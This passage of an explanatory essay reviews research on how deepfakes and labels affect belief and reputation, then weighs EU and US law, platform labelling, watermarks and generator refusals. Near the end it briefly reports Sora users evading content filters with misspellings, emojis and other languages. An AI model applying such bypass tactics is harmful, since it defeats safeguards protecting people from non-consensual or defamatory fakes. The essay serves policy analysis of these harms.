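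Some participants watched a genuine political speech and others watched a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Pelosi appeared to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol and to suggest that Americans needed to fight to win their country back. In the Dutch deepfake, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appeared to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Actors provided the voices and the pictures had small glitches, so viewers could become suspicious of the recording as well as the content. The deepfakes were not labelled as fake.

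In both countries, participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine videos, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. The participants' political views didn't change. For example, Americans who watched the fake Pelosi seem to defend the rioters became no more sympathetic to the riot.

According to the title of Petrova's article, this happened "even when viewers realize they are fake". But the results she describes are averages across all viewers, so they don't show how much of the damage came from the minority who may have believed the videos. The content also differed, and sympathy for rioters would hurt Pelosi far more than an ordinary address would.

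Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician. Supporters who believed the video would have been shocked to hear Pelosi defend the rioters, which would easily explain the drop. It is harder to explain if they all knew the video was fake, because they might then have felt angry with the forger or sorry for Pelosi. Even so, watching a favourite politician say something repellent could be unpleasant enough to leave a lingering feeling that lowered their opinion of her.

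Petrova explains that opponents' ratings were already so low that they had little room to fall, so the small effect on them doesn't show that they were immune. Someone who rates Pelosi at 1.5 on a scale that starts at 1 can lower their rating by only half a point, however disgusted they are. This may also be why Thorson found the reverse pattern, with the damage lasting among people from the opposing party. Her candidates were invented, so opponents had no long-standing hatred of them and their ratings could still drop.

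The fact-checks are better evidence that the damage didn't depend on belief. Immediately after the video, some participants read a fact-check that refuted, point by point, what the politician had seemed to say. It made them believe the video even less but didn't restore their opinion of the politician.

An affective echo would produce this result, but there are two other possible explanations. First, most viewers already disbelieved the video, so the fact-check may have had few people left to persuade. If it reduced the share of believers from 30 to 20 per cent, and believers rated the politician one point lower than other viewers did, the average rating would recover by only 0.1 points, which a study could easily miss. Second, if the fact-check refuted only the statements in the speech, viewers may still have thought that the politician made them, and disliked the politician for it.

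Dan, by contrast, found that a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced, and sometimes eliminated, the damage that fake scandal videos had done to people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions towards an innocent politician. Both findings can be right. If Dan's viewers thought worse of the politician because they believed in the scandal, a fact-check that cleared the politician would remove the cause. It can't do that for people who never believed the video but disliked what they saw anyway. To test this explanation, researchers would need to show people both kinds of video with the same fact-check.

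Another possibility is that attitudes rarely move much in either direction. For *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (2022), Coppock, Gross and colleagues, including Thorson, ran eight experiments during the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, and the improvement lasted for a while, but the effects on attitudes were minuscule. That would be a failure of the fact-checks only if the falsehoods had changed attitudes in the first place. Voters who had heard about the candidates for months probably had firm opinions that neither a falsehood nor its correction would alter much.

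In the deepfake experiment, some participants watched the video a second time. In the United States, the second viewing damaged Pelosi's reputation further without making the video more believable, so the illusory truth effect can't explain the added damage. The result fits the idea that feelings and beliefs can change separately. However, the damage from a single viewing was fading during the week, so the second viewing may mainly have restored what had faded. Dutch participants showed no added damage, which is another reason for caution.

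By the last survey, most of the damage had faded in both countries. Being liked less for a few days may hardly matter to a politician with years left in office, but it could matter a good deal if the video came out just before an election. People outside an experiment may also see the clip again, or others with the same message, before their opinion has recovered. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, refuted accusations still had a small effect after two days, but participants didn't know the candidates beforehand. Participants who already had a settled opinion of Pelosi or Buma could return to it.

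Before watching the video, some participants read a general media literacy message with tips on questioning news sources and spotting invented stories. It made almost no difference. Most viewers found the deepfakes hard to believe without any help, so advice on spotting fakes had little to add. The training in the inoculation studies dealt with emotional manipulation instead, which may be why it protected the candidates' ratings.

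### Sexually explicit images

Emotion and belief are particularly hard to separate when the fake is sexual. *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* reports an experiment in which 1,904 Americans scrolled through a mock social media feed. Each feed contained an explicit image of a fictitious politician, a private but non-explicit image, or a control image. People who saw the explicit image felt less warmly towards the politician, thought them less trustworthy and competent, and were less willing to vote for them. The damage was greater for male politicians than for female ones, which surprised the researchers.

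The abstract doesn't mention a label telling participants that the images were artificial, or a question about whether they had noticed, and it describes such imagery as "hyperrealistic". The experiment therefore shows that explicit synthetic images can lose a politician votes, but not whether they do so when people recognise them as fake. Participants who thought the picture was real may have judged the politician reckless or disapproved on moral grounds. Participants also had no earlier knowledge of the politician to weigh against the image.

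Ching and colleagues note that other researchers expect explicit deepfakes to harm a person's reputation even after viewers have identified them as fake, because they show the person in a realistic and humiliating position. Researchers could test this by showing another group the image labelled as fake. If that group still rated the politician lower than people who saw only the control image did, they would be thinking less of the politician for something they knew someone else had done to them.

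## Whether people forget that something was fake

Clark and Lewandowsky asked viewers about the bribe straight after the video, while the warning was still fresh. Outside an experiment, someone might watch a labelled fake in spring and not think about the mayor again until an election in autumn. By then they may remember the envelope but forget that the video was labelled as fake.

### How people work out where a memory came from

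*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) proposes that people infer where a memory came from rather than simply looking it up. They use clues such as how much visual detail the memory has, whether it brings back a time and place, and what they felt or thought. If those clues aren't enough, they may go by how familiar the memory seems or how easily it comes to mind. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of deciding whether you read about an alien invasion in a tabloid or a news magazine.

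Suppose that just after watching the bribe video, 80 per cent of viewers remember its content and 80 per cent remember the label. Months later, 50 per cent remember the content but only 20 per cent remember the label. If the two memories are independent, the share of viewers who remember the content without the label is:

straight away: 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 16 per cent

months later: 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 40 per cent

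The share has more than doubled, although fewer people remember the video at all. Remembering the label and remembering the content probably aren't independent, since people who watched closely are more likely to remember both. If everyone who remembers the label also remembers the content, the share rises from zero to 30 per cent instead. In both cases, the share rises only because the example assumes that people forget the label faster than the content.

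Someone who forgets the label loses their best reason to reject the video, but they won't necessarily believe the bribe happened. They may still doubt the video because of where they saw it or because they trust the mayor.

Time may not be the only cause of such mistakes. The University of Bristol's *The suggestibility effect* contrasts the idea that memory of a source fades with the framework's prediction that people make more mistakes when sources are less distinctive. A labelled fake and a genuine news clip can appear minutes apart in the same app, so the label may be one of the few things that distinguish them.

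### Losing track of what AI made

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people remember which parts of their work came from AI. The researchers asked 184 adults in the United States and Britain to come up with 40 ideas for solving problems such as plastic in the oceans, and to write a sentence about each. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they recognised 87 per cent of the solutions they had worked on, but correctly identified the source of only 66 per cent of the ideas and 73 per cent of the sentences.

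Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses. A statistical model that separates memory from guessing suggested that participants truly remembered the source for only 39 per cent of the ideas they recognised, and for 62 per cent of the sentences. They did worst when they had used AI for one step but not the other:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Estimated chance of remembering the idea's source correctly |
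|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92% |
| Participant alone | With AI | 64% |
| With AI | Participant alone | 38% |
| With AI | With AI | 79% |

People who had put an AI-assisted idea into their own words usually remembered it as their own. They rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100, and were no more confident when right than when wrong. If the same holds for video, a viewer who misremembers a fake as a news report may feel no doubt about it.

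The mixed cases resemble the Schumer advertisement, which combined real words with an invented performance. Viewers might later struggle to remember which part was real. But Zindulka and colleagues didn't show anyone labelled media, and people's memory of things they made differs from their memory of things they watched. The study shows that people can remember content after forgetting its source, but not how long they would remember a label on a video.

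*The influence of fake news on face-trait learning* tested memory for a label more directly. Its 128 participants saw Twitter posts that paired faces with flattering or unflattering information, some with a tag saying the headline was disputed. They then rated how confident they were that each face had come with a disputed headline. The average rating was −5.13 for faces that had and −7.47 for faces that hadn't. People could tell the two apart, but only barely, and the negative averages suggest that they tended to think neither kind had been tagged.

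In another study, *Fake news and false memory formation in the psychology debate*, people who got no disclaimer reported more false memories on the eighth day than on the first, while those who got one showed no significant increase. The two groups didn't differ significantly from each other on the eighth day, so this is weak evidence that the disclaimer had a lasting benefit.

### The sleeper effect

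During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues measured American soldiers' opinions after they watched an army propaganda film. The film's effect on their opinions was larger after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers called this increase a sleeper effect and suggested that the soldiers had forgotten the film's suspect source but remembered its message.

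Later experiments complicated this explanation, because many people could still name an untrustworthy source when asked. Hovland and Walter Weiss proposed in 1951 that the link between message and source weakens, so people can recall the message without thinking of its source. Similarly, someone might remember, when asked, that the mayor's video had a label, yet not think of the label when they see the mayor's name on a ballot.

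The effect proved hard to reproduce. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, ran 17 experiments to find out when it occurs. In many of them, participants read letters from viewers of an imaginary television talk show, along with a notice attacking the writer's credibility. The researchers concluded that a sleeper effect occurs reliably when people:

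- pay attention to the important arguments in the message,
- receive the discrediting notice after the message, and
- rate how trustworthy the source is immediately after the notice.

Their summary lists 29 tests of the effect. In the 14 where the notice came first, the average change was about −0.02 standard deviations, so persuasion didn't grow. In the 15 where it came afterwards, the average was 0.11. These are simple averages that ignore differences in sample size. In the first 16 experiments, the "delay" consisted of screens within one session rather than days.

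The last experiment used an article against a four-day working week and a real delay of six weeks. When the notice came before the article, the change was −0.08. When it came afterwards, the change was 0.30 for the full article and 0.23 for a shorter one, but only the 0.30 increase was statistically significant.

Pratkanis and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that the message and the notice have opposite effects, which fade at different rates. Suppose an article raises support for a policy by 20 points and the notice lowers it by 20, leaving no overall change at first. If six weeks later the article still adds 10 points but the notice subtracts only 4, support has risen by 6 points without anyone seeing the article again.

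Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of data. They distinguish an absolute sleeper effect, in which a discredited message really gains force, from a relative one, in which it merely holds up better than a credible message does. On average, they found only the relative effect:

| What people received | Average change in agreement over time, in standard deviations |
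|---|---|
| Message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| Message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

Agreement with discredited messages grew no more among people who received them than among people who received no message. The gap between trusted and distrusted messages narrowed mainly because the trusted ones became less persuasive. The difference between labelled and unlabelled fakes could shrink in the same way, as people who saw the unlabelled fake gradually stop being influenced by it. Researchers who compare only these two groups could mistake this for the label wearing off.

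Kumkale and Albarracín did, however, find an absolute effect when the reason for distrust came after the message and people were both able and motivated to think about the message. Under those conditions, agreement rose by 0.25 standard deviations. A viewer who cares about local politics, watches the bribe video closely and reads a correction the next day would meet these conditions.

The average study had too few participants to detect a small effect, and only 22 per cent of the data sets included a measure of whether people remembered the reason to distrust the message. We therefore know much more about whether opinions shifted than about whether people had forgotten the warning. The more recent *The continued influence effect and situation models* uses a 45-minute delay on the assumption that this removes the immediate influence of a source's credibility.

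These experiments also mostly used written arguments. A reader can reasonably be persuaded by an argument without remembering who wrote it, as with the policy arguments that Gallegos and colleagues labelled as AI-written. But a viewer who forgets the label on the bribe video may treat worthless footage as evidence.

Underwood and Pezdek (1998) linked the sleeper effect to the misinformation effect in *Memory suggestibility as an example of the sleeper effect*. If they are right, a witness could at first resist a misleading detail from a source they distrust, then accept it once they forget where it came from.

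A thorough correction may prevent a delayed increase. *Debriefing works* describes a follow-up with about 1,500 people, some of whom had read fabricated health stories a week earlier and then learned that they were false. This group was no more likely to intend to act on the stories than people who hadn't seen them before, and was slightly less likely to for a story about coffee. The comparison measured intentions, not beliefs.

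### Fake headlines two weeks later

Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, tested warnings like those on social media. In February 2019, they showed Americans 15 political and other news headlines, each with a photograph. Three were fake, including one claiming that the head of the Republican National Committee had insulted Trump in a closed meeting. Participants were told that these stories were "entirely made up and false" either before seeing the headline, while seeing it (in a box below), or after rating its accuracy. The analysis covered 418 people who returned two weeks later and rated the headlines again without warnings.

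Warnings worked well at first. On a scale from 1 to 5, people warned beforehand rated invented stories that suited their politics 1.28 points lower than people who hadn't yet been warned, and stories that suited the other party 0.73 points lower. Two weeks later, the people warned beforehand were only 0.14 points below those warned afterwards, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On average, participants now called 1.36 of the three invented stories true, even though the researchers had reminded them at the end of the first session that the flagged stories were made up.

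The warnings may still have had some effect in the second session. Everyone had received one by then, including those who had rated the headlines first, so Grady and colleagues had no group that saw the invented headlines without ever learning that they were false. Such a group might have believed them even more.

Some participants seem to have forgotten where they had seen the stories. About 20 per cent remembered coming across at least one of the invented stories outside the study, which was impossible because the researchers had made them up. Belief rose more among these people than among the others. Participants who had been warned beforehand also believed a story more in the second session if they were surer they had seen it in the first. Familiarity may have made the stories seem true once the warning's effect had faded, although people who believe a story may also be readier to say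 they remember it. The researchers didn't ask whether participants remembered the warnings.

### Before, during or after

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) compared the same three moments on a larger scale. Across two experiments, 2,683 participants rated 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag while reading each headline, or immediately before or after, and others saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

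Tags shown after a headline reduced misclassification a week later by 25.3 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for tags shown with it. Tags shown before the headline increased misclassification by 6.6 per cent in one experiment and reduced it by 5.7 per cent in the other. These figures include true headlines that had been tagged as true. For false headlines alone, the difference between tags shown with the headline and tags shown after it could be due to chance, though people often cite the results as evidence that corrections should come after a fake.

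The table compares the later ratings of false headlines in the two studies. Negative numbers mean less belief.

| Timing of the warning | Brashier and colleagues, compared with no tag (scale of 1 to 4) | Grady and colleagues, compared with a warning beforehand (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.04 (not significant) | – |
| With the headline | −0.08 | +0.29 |
| After | −0.12 | +0.14 (not significant) |

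The studies had different results for warnings shown before a headline. In the larger one, these warnings had no clear benefit for false headlines after a week, while in the smaller one they worked slightly better than labels below the headline. The difference may come from the warnings themselves. Brashier and colleagues used brief tags, and suggest that people who see a tag first might ignore the headline and so never store it in memory as false. Grady and colleagues covered each invented headline with a notice that people had to click through, which is harder to overlook, and used only three such headlines, compared with 18 in the other study.

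Brashier and colleagues think that a tag shown after a headline works like feedback on a test. Readers commit to an answer, then find out whether they were right, and surprising feedback is easier to remember. This advantage may be smaller for people who scroll past a clip without forming an opinion about it. Even with the best timing, tags lowered belief in false headlines by only 0.12 points after a week, so a one-word tag has little lasting effect whenever it appears.

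These results are compatible with the sleeper effect, which occurs mainly when the reason for distrust comes last, because belief can rise after a correction and still end up lower than it would after a warning. Suppose that with a warning beforehand, 40 per cent of people believe in the mayor's bribe, and this share stays the same over time. With a correction afterwards, the share falls to 10 per cent, then rises to 30. Only the correction produces a sleeper effect, but it still leaves fewer people believing in the bribe.

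### The claim that warnings backfire

Some researchers have suggested that a warning can eventually make a falsehood more believable. Repeating a claim to deny it makes the claim familiar, and that familiarity may last longer than people's memory of the denial.

Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, tested this with 32 people aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86. Participants read health claims, such as that corn chips contain twice as much fat as potato chips, and after each one they saw the word "true" or "false". Some claims appeared once and others three times, always with the same word. (All the claims were in fact true. The researchers didn't want to teach anyone false medical information, so they assigned the words arbitrarily and explained this afterwards.)

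After half an hour, older adults misremembered as true 28 per cent of the claims they had seen marked false once, but only 17 per cent of those marked false three times. After three days, they were more likely to call a claim true if they had seen it marked false three times rather than once. Younger adults didn't show this reversal. Skurnik and colleagues attribute it to older people losing details of context faster, while their sense of familiarity stays largely intact.

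The finding doesn't show that older adults would have been better off without any warning. The study compared three warnings with one, and didn't measure baseline belief in a group that had never encountered the claims. It was also small, and tested each participant after only one of the two delays.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) looked for one where it seemed most likely, among people who first hear of a false claim from its correction. In three experiments with 1,718 participants in total, some people saw unfamiliar claims only in posts that marked them as true or false. A week later, those who had seen false claims corrected didn't hold stronger misconceptions than people who had never seen the claims.

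Ecker and colleagues also discuss work by Swire and others, who followed people for up to three weeks after correcting false claims. Belief in the claims rose again over time, but even elderly participants still believed them less than they had before the correction.

The same has held for other kinds of claim. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, failed to replicate an earlier backfire effect with vaccine myths. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* likewise found that corrections of news events generally didn't backfire, even after a week. But in a set of scenarios that made readers sceptical of the correction, their written answers showed a backfire effect, although their ratings didn't. For example, a city spokesperson's denial might strengthen suspicion among people who distrust the local government.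 A mayor who personally announces that the bribe video is fake could run the same risk.

The experiment by Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick is similar to seeing a fake only with its label, and it supports the view that such fakes are harmless. But its posts came from a fact-checker and were written to tell readers whether each claim was true. A labelled deepfake might instead be a minute of video of a mayor taking money, with the denial in a corner of the screen.

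### Whether absurdity outlasts a label

Viewers can remember a scene but forget that it was labeled as fake. If the scene itself is absurd, such as a president riding a whale, anyone who remembers it also remembers the reason to disbelieve it.

This fits the source monitoring account, in which people use the content of a memory to work out where it came from. When Zindulka and colleagues asked participants how they had decided what came from AI, 58 per cent mentioned writing style and 11 per cent mentioned content. An absurd scene is a much better clue to a memory's origin than writing style is.

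But the protection works only if the viewer remembers the scene in enough detail, and memory might keep a milder version. Someone who has forgotten the whale could be left with the impression that the president once pulled some stunt at sea, which is no longer absurd. The AI video of Trump dumping sludge on protesters might become a vague memory that he did something contemptuous to them. (Posting the video was arguably contemptuous, so that memory wouldn't be entirely wrong.)

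People may also forget the visible flaws in a fake. In the botched royal wedding photograph, a motorcycle without a front wheel shows that the image is fake, but it is a small detail in a picture mainly about the protesters. A viewer who remembers the protest but forgets the motorcycle no longer has the evidence of forgery, much as if they had forgotten a label. If people do forget such flaws, crude fakes with believable content would become more misleading over time, while absurd ones would stay harmless as long as people remembered what made them absurd.

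All of this is conjecture. Grady and colleagues deliberately chose made-up claims that people across the political spectrum found believable. Skurnik and colleagues used claims that weren't obviously true or false, and Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick left very unbelievable claims out of their first experiment. Research on long delays is also scarce in general. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) classified only 40 of 360 results as involving statements marked false, and only 41 as having a delay of more than a week.

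The evidence is indirect and mixed. Appel and Richter found that false claims in fiction became more persuasive over two weeks, as one would expect if readers remembered the claims but forgot they came from a story. The forged speeches attributed to Pelosi and Buma did most of their damage immediately, and it largely faded within a week. If viewers had gradually come to remember the speeches as something more plausible, the damage should have lasted or grown, although a week may be too short for that to happen.

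To find out whether a fake video of the president riding a whale still affects viewers a month later, researchers would need to ask them what they remember in their own words, then whether he had ever performed a publicity stunt with an animal. They would also need to compare the answers with those of people who never saw the video. Asking whether he rode a whale would not reveal a vaguer false belief, because viewers would reject that idea as quickly as they did at first.

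## What the evidence implies for video generators, platforms and law

Most rules about synthetic media apply only to fakes that could pass for real. Lawmakers have good reason for this limit, because a rule covering every artificial picture would also cover cartoons, film effects and jokes. But the limit leaves out fakes that viewers recognize as fake, even if those fakes still make them think worse of the person shown.

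### Where the rules treat an obvious fake as harmless

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to disclose any "deep fake" they make. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be ...". The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

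In guidelines dated 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) excludes scenes from the definition if they defy the laws of nature and have "no potential to mislead". Its examples include people flying unaided, elephants driving cars and a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. The video of the president on the whale is harder to classify because both exist and the scene is physically possible, so whoever made it would have to judge whether it could mislead anyone.

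The European Commission wants the test for a deep fake to consider everyone who can reasonably be expected to see the video, including children, older people and people who know little about AI, rather than just an average viewer. If the video would deceive these groups, it may count as a deep fake, even if its maker never meant to deceive anyone. This protects people who might be fooled, but it doesn't protect a politician whose reputation suffers among viewers who weren't fooled.

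When a deep fake is part of an "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional work, its maker must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Under the guidelines' strict reading of "evidently", the ordinary disclosure duty applies if the audience might be unsure what kind of work it is, or if the work is partly meant to inform. An advertisement like the fake Chuck Schumer one, which put his real words into an invented performance, might well need the ordinary label in Europe.

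The duty also doesn't cover many of the people who make fakes. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media falls outside the Act. The company behind the generator must still put a mark in the file that software can detect. For generators already on the market in August, this requirement began on 2 December 2026. Viewers can't see the mark, so they will learn of it only if the platform checks for it and adds a label.

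In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish real or artificial intimate images of people without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers an artificial image only if a reasonable person, looking at it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". An image of a classmate's face pasted clumsily onto a naked body might fail that test, even though it could still humiliate the classmate.

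Europe's newest rule on intimate images depends less on deception. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. "Realistic" describes how the person looks or sounds, "regardless of the realism of the context". A lifelike nude of a real woman standing on the moon is therefore covered, although nobody would think she had been there. The ban makes no exception for labelled images, but it excludes "cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a person's body", so some crude or absurd fakes are not covered.

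Platforms make a similar distinction. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that Google announced for YouTube in March 2024. Creators must disclose content that they have meaningfully altered or generated if it "seems realistic". Google's example of content they don't have to disclose was someone riding a unicorn through a fantastical world.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in 2024 that users must label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio. It also stopped removing videos merely for being manipulated and began labelling them "AI info" instead. The change followed a ruling by its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The case concerned real footage of Joe Biden putting a voting sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest. Someone had looped it so that he seemed to touch her repeatedly,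 and the caption called him a paedophile. The Board let the video stay up, partly because the edit was so obvious that it was unlikely to mislead the average user about the video's authenticity.

That reasoning addresses only whether the footage itself misleads viewers. A viewer who notices the loop knows that Biden didn't keep touching his granddaughter, but spotting the edit doesn't refute the much broader accusation in the caption. Similarly, the doctored wedding photographs and the forged Ursula von der Leyen video looked poorly made, but their claims were believable.

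### What labels do to belief and sharing

Specific labels reduce a fake's influence but don't reliably eliminate it, and they have less effect on sharing than on belief. When Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on misleading AI images, the labels reduced people's stated willingness to share a post by 0.15 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.11 in the other, about half as much as they reduced belief. A label that said only "AI-generated" reduced willingness to share by 0.04 and 0.07, and either result could be due to chance.

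Gamage and colleagues found something similar when they tested ten label designs on 911 people. The labels made people more likely to think AI had made the content, but didn't significantly change whether they would like it, comment on it or share it. Neither study proves that such labels have no effect on sharing. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the confidence interval for the "AI-generated" label runs from −0.15 to 0.08, so the label might have worked as well as the average one. Gamage and colleagues split their participants into eleven groups of only about 83 people each. Both studies also asked people what they would do instead of watching what they did.

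Still, labels probably have only a weak effect on sharing, because people share things that are funny or that make the other side look bad. Someone who shares the video of Trump dumping sludge on protesters already knows it is artificial, so a label gives them no new information.

Article 50 requires people to disclose that content is artificial, but not to say which parts are untrue. The image experiments and the research on jurors both suggest that this is the less effective kind of label, because people discount something more readily when they know what is wrong with it. A more specific label on the mayor's video might read "This meeting never took place", and one on the Schumer advertisement might read "He said these words to a news outlet, but this footage is invented". Nobody has tested labels this specific on political video.

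Such labels take a lot of work, though. Software can detect a mark showing that a generator made the file, but someone has to investigate whether the mayor met anybody. Putting "could mislead" on every AI video would take less work, but the warning would be wrong about most of them, and people would soon learn to ignore it. A platform could reasonably use the plain label widely and save the fuller one for believable claims about real people and events.

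A label also has to be noticeable. Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study said they didn't notice the small banner under the image at first, even though they were looking at a single post. The researchers suggest that a screen covering the image until the viewer clicks through might work better. Who issues the label may matter too. Clark and Lewandowsky suspect that viewers didn't trust their warning much, and propose testing whether people would trust a fact-checker, the police or the video's creator more than a platform.

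Even a label that people believe may do less to weaken the effect of unpleasant content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people looked at real photographs of faces that researchers had described as either authentic or AI-generated. When people believed a smile was artificial, their usual early emotional response to it largely disappeared, but believing an angry face was artificial didn't change their response to it. If that also holds for video, a label might make a flattering fake less appealing without making a hostile one less damaging, which would help to explain why the forged speeches hurt Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma among viewers who mostly disbelieved them. But the experiment used photographs of strangers, and people may respond differently to a speech by a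 familiar politician.

### Labels that stay with the file

In July 2024, the YouTuber Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls called it a parody in the title. Elon Musk then shared the video on X without saying it was a parody, and many people probably saw only his post.

The second bribe experiment, in which a specific warning removed 63 per cent of the video's effect, gives a rough idea of what a lost label costs. If half of the audience sees a copy without the label, the average rating of guilt lies halfway between the ratings with and without the warning:

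(2.14 + 0.62) / 2 = 1.38

The label then removes (2.14 − 1.38) / 2.43, or 31 per cent, of the effect across the whole audience. A slightly less effective label that stays on every copy could reduce the overall effect more than a better one that disappears when someone reposts the video.

The EU's code of practice, which gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 50, addresses this problem. Companies that sign it agree to put visible labels directly into the content, unless the platform can display the label over it (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Companies that make generators agree to do their best to make their machine-readable marks impossible to remove. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section on marks. The European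 Commission lists Bulgari and Lufthansa among the signatories to the section on visible labels, but not Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. The legal duty to label falls on whoever uses the generator, so their absence isn't necessarily a failing. But the companies best placed to put a visible label on every video have mostly committed to invisible marks, and the code only encourages them to offer users a visible label as an option.

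An invisible mark can still help if it survives reposting, because the next platform can read it and restore the label. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes Google's own watermark, SynthID, and its partnerships with Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and other companies to promote trust across platforms. However, a mark doesn't help if the generator doesn't add one or the platform doesn't look for it.

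Users of AI video know that watermarks can be removed. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, analysed 254 comments on videos from OpenAI's Sora app, which put a visible watermark on its videos. One commenter wrote, "Someone removes the watermark and people will think it's real." Others worried about mothers and elderly people on Facebook.

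### Limits on repeated recommendation

A platform could leave a fake online but stop recommending it to people who have already seen it. This would restrict speech less than removing it would, because anyone could still search for it or send it to a friend.

The evidence suggests that limiting repeat showings of fake videos would have a modest benefit. Much of the gain in belief comes from the first showing, which a limit can't prevent, and repetition adds very little belief in absurd claims. The best argument for a limit is that repeat viewing may worsen feelings toward the person shown. A second viewing of the fake Pelosi speech further damaged her reputation, although the Dutch video showed no such effect.

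Showing the fake to fewer people should help more, because those who never see it avoid its effects. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest combining labels with demotion, which means ranking a post lower so that fewer people see it. It would make sense for platforms to start with believable accusations that appear shortly before an election, when a few days of damage could matter. Outside researchers can't easily test either measure, because only the platforms control what they recommend and know who has seen what.

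### Removal

Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that labels are not enough and that lawmakers and platforms should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes. They cite their first experiment, which asked participants whether John Carter was suitable to hold a public position. On a scale from −3 to +3, where higher scores meant less suitable, people who saw the labelled confession averaged 1.45 and people who saw the control clip averaged 0.13 (d = 1.02). If voters reacted the same way to a real candidate, an opponent could damage that candidate with a fake even if the platform labelled it immediately.

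Removing a fake video would protect people who haven't seen it from any influence it would still have with a label. Removal can't undo the video's influence on people who have already watched it, and none of these experiments tested removal. Removing a video can also draw attention to it, and the poster's supporters may take the removal as a sign that the video was true.

The recommendation is also broader than the evidence, which comes from believable confessions by strangers. Clark and Lewandowsky criticise earlier studies for relying on a satirical deepfake, because reactions to satire may not carry over to serious fakes. By the same reasoning, their results from serious fakes may not carry over to satire. Their findings support considering removal for a video like the mayor's bribe, but provide hardly any reason to remove the one of the president on the whale.

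YouTube has a process that could make such distinctions. In June 2024 it began letting people ask it to remove AI content that imitates their face or voice. It considers whether the content is realistic, whether the uploader disclosed that it is artificial, whether it is parody or satire, and whether it shows a public figure doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a candidate. These are mostly the right criteria, but disclosure shouldn't count for much when a video shows a believable crime, because so many people relied on the labelled confessions.

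### Refusal and consent

When a generator refuses to make a fake video, nobody is exposed to it and nobody has to find it afterwards. Refusals have mostly covered fakes of real people.

When OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025, it blocked videos of living public figures unless they had recorded themselves for the app and agreed to its use of their likeness. Ordinary users could also decide who was allowed to put them in a video. Historical figures had no such protection, and people soon made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI paused videos of him that October after his estate complained. Probably hardly anyone believed that the videos were real footage of King. A clearer label wouldn't have helped, because his family objected to what people were making him do.

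Elon Musk's company xAI had looser rules for its Grok generator. In January 2026, after users had made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Under the EU's new ban, a company may not put a generator on the market without reasonable safeguards if non-consensual intimate images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The EU lists several possible safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Distributors of systems specifically meant to make intimate images also need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the people shown.

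Video generators' refusals don't block every prohibited request. Shen and colleagues found Sora users sharing ways to get around its filters with misspellings, emojis and other languages, although many users also told each other off for misusing real people's images. People can also run some generators on their own computers, where no company can see what they ask for.

Consent is a good test for intimate images, which do harm even when nobody believes them, and a reasonable one for fakes of private individuals generally. It works badly for political satire. Few politicians would agree to be ridiculed in a video, so a strict consent rule would let them decide who may make fun of them. It would also let Trump approve flattering fakes of himself, as in the official White House videos, while refusing every hostile one.

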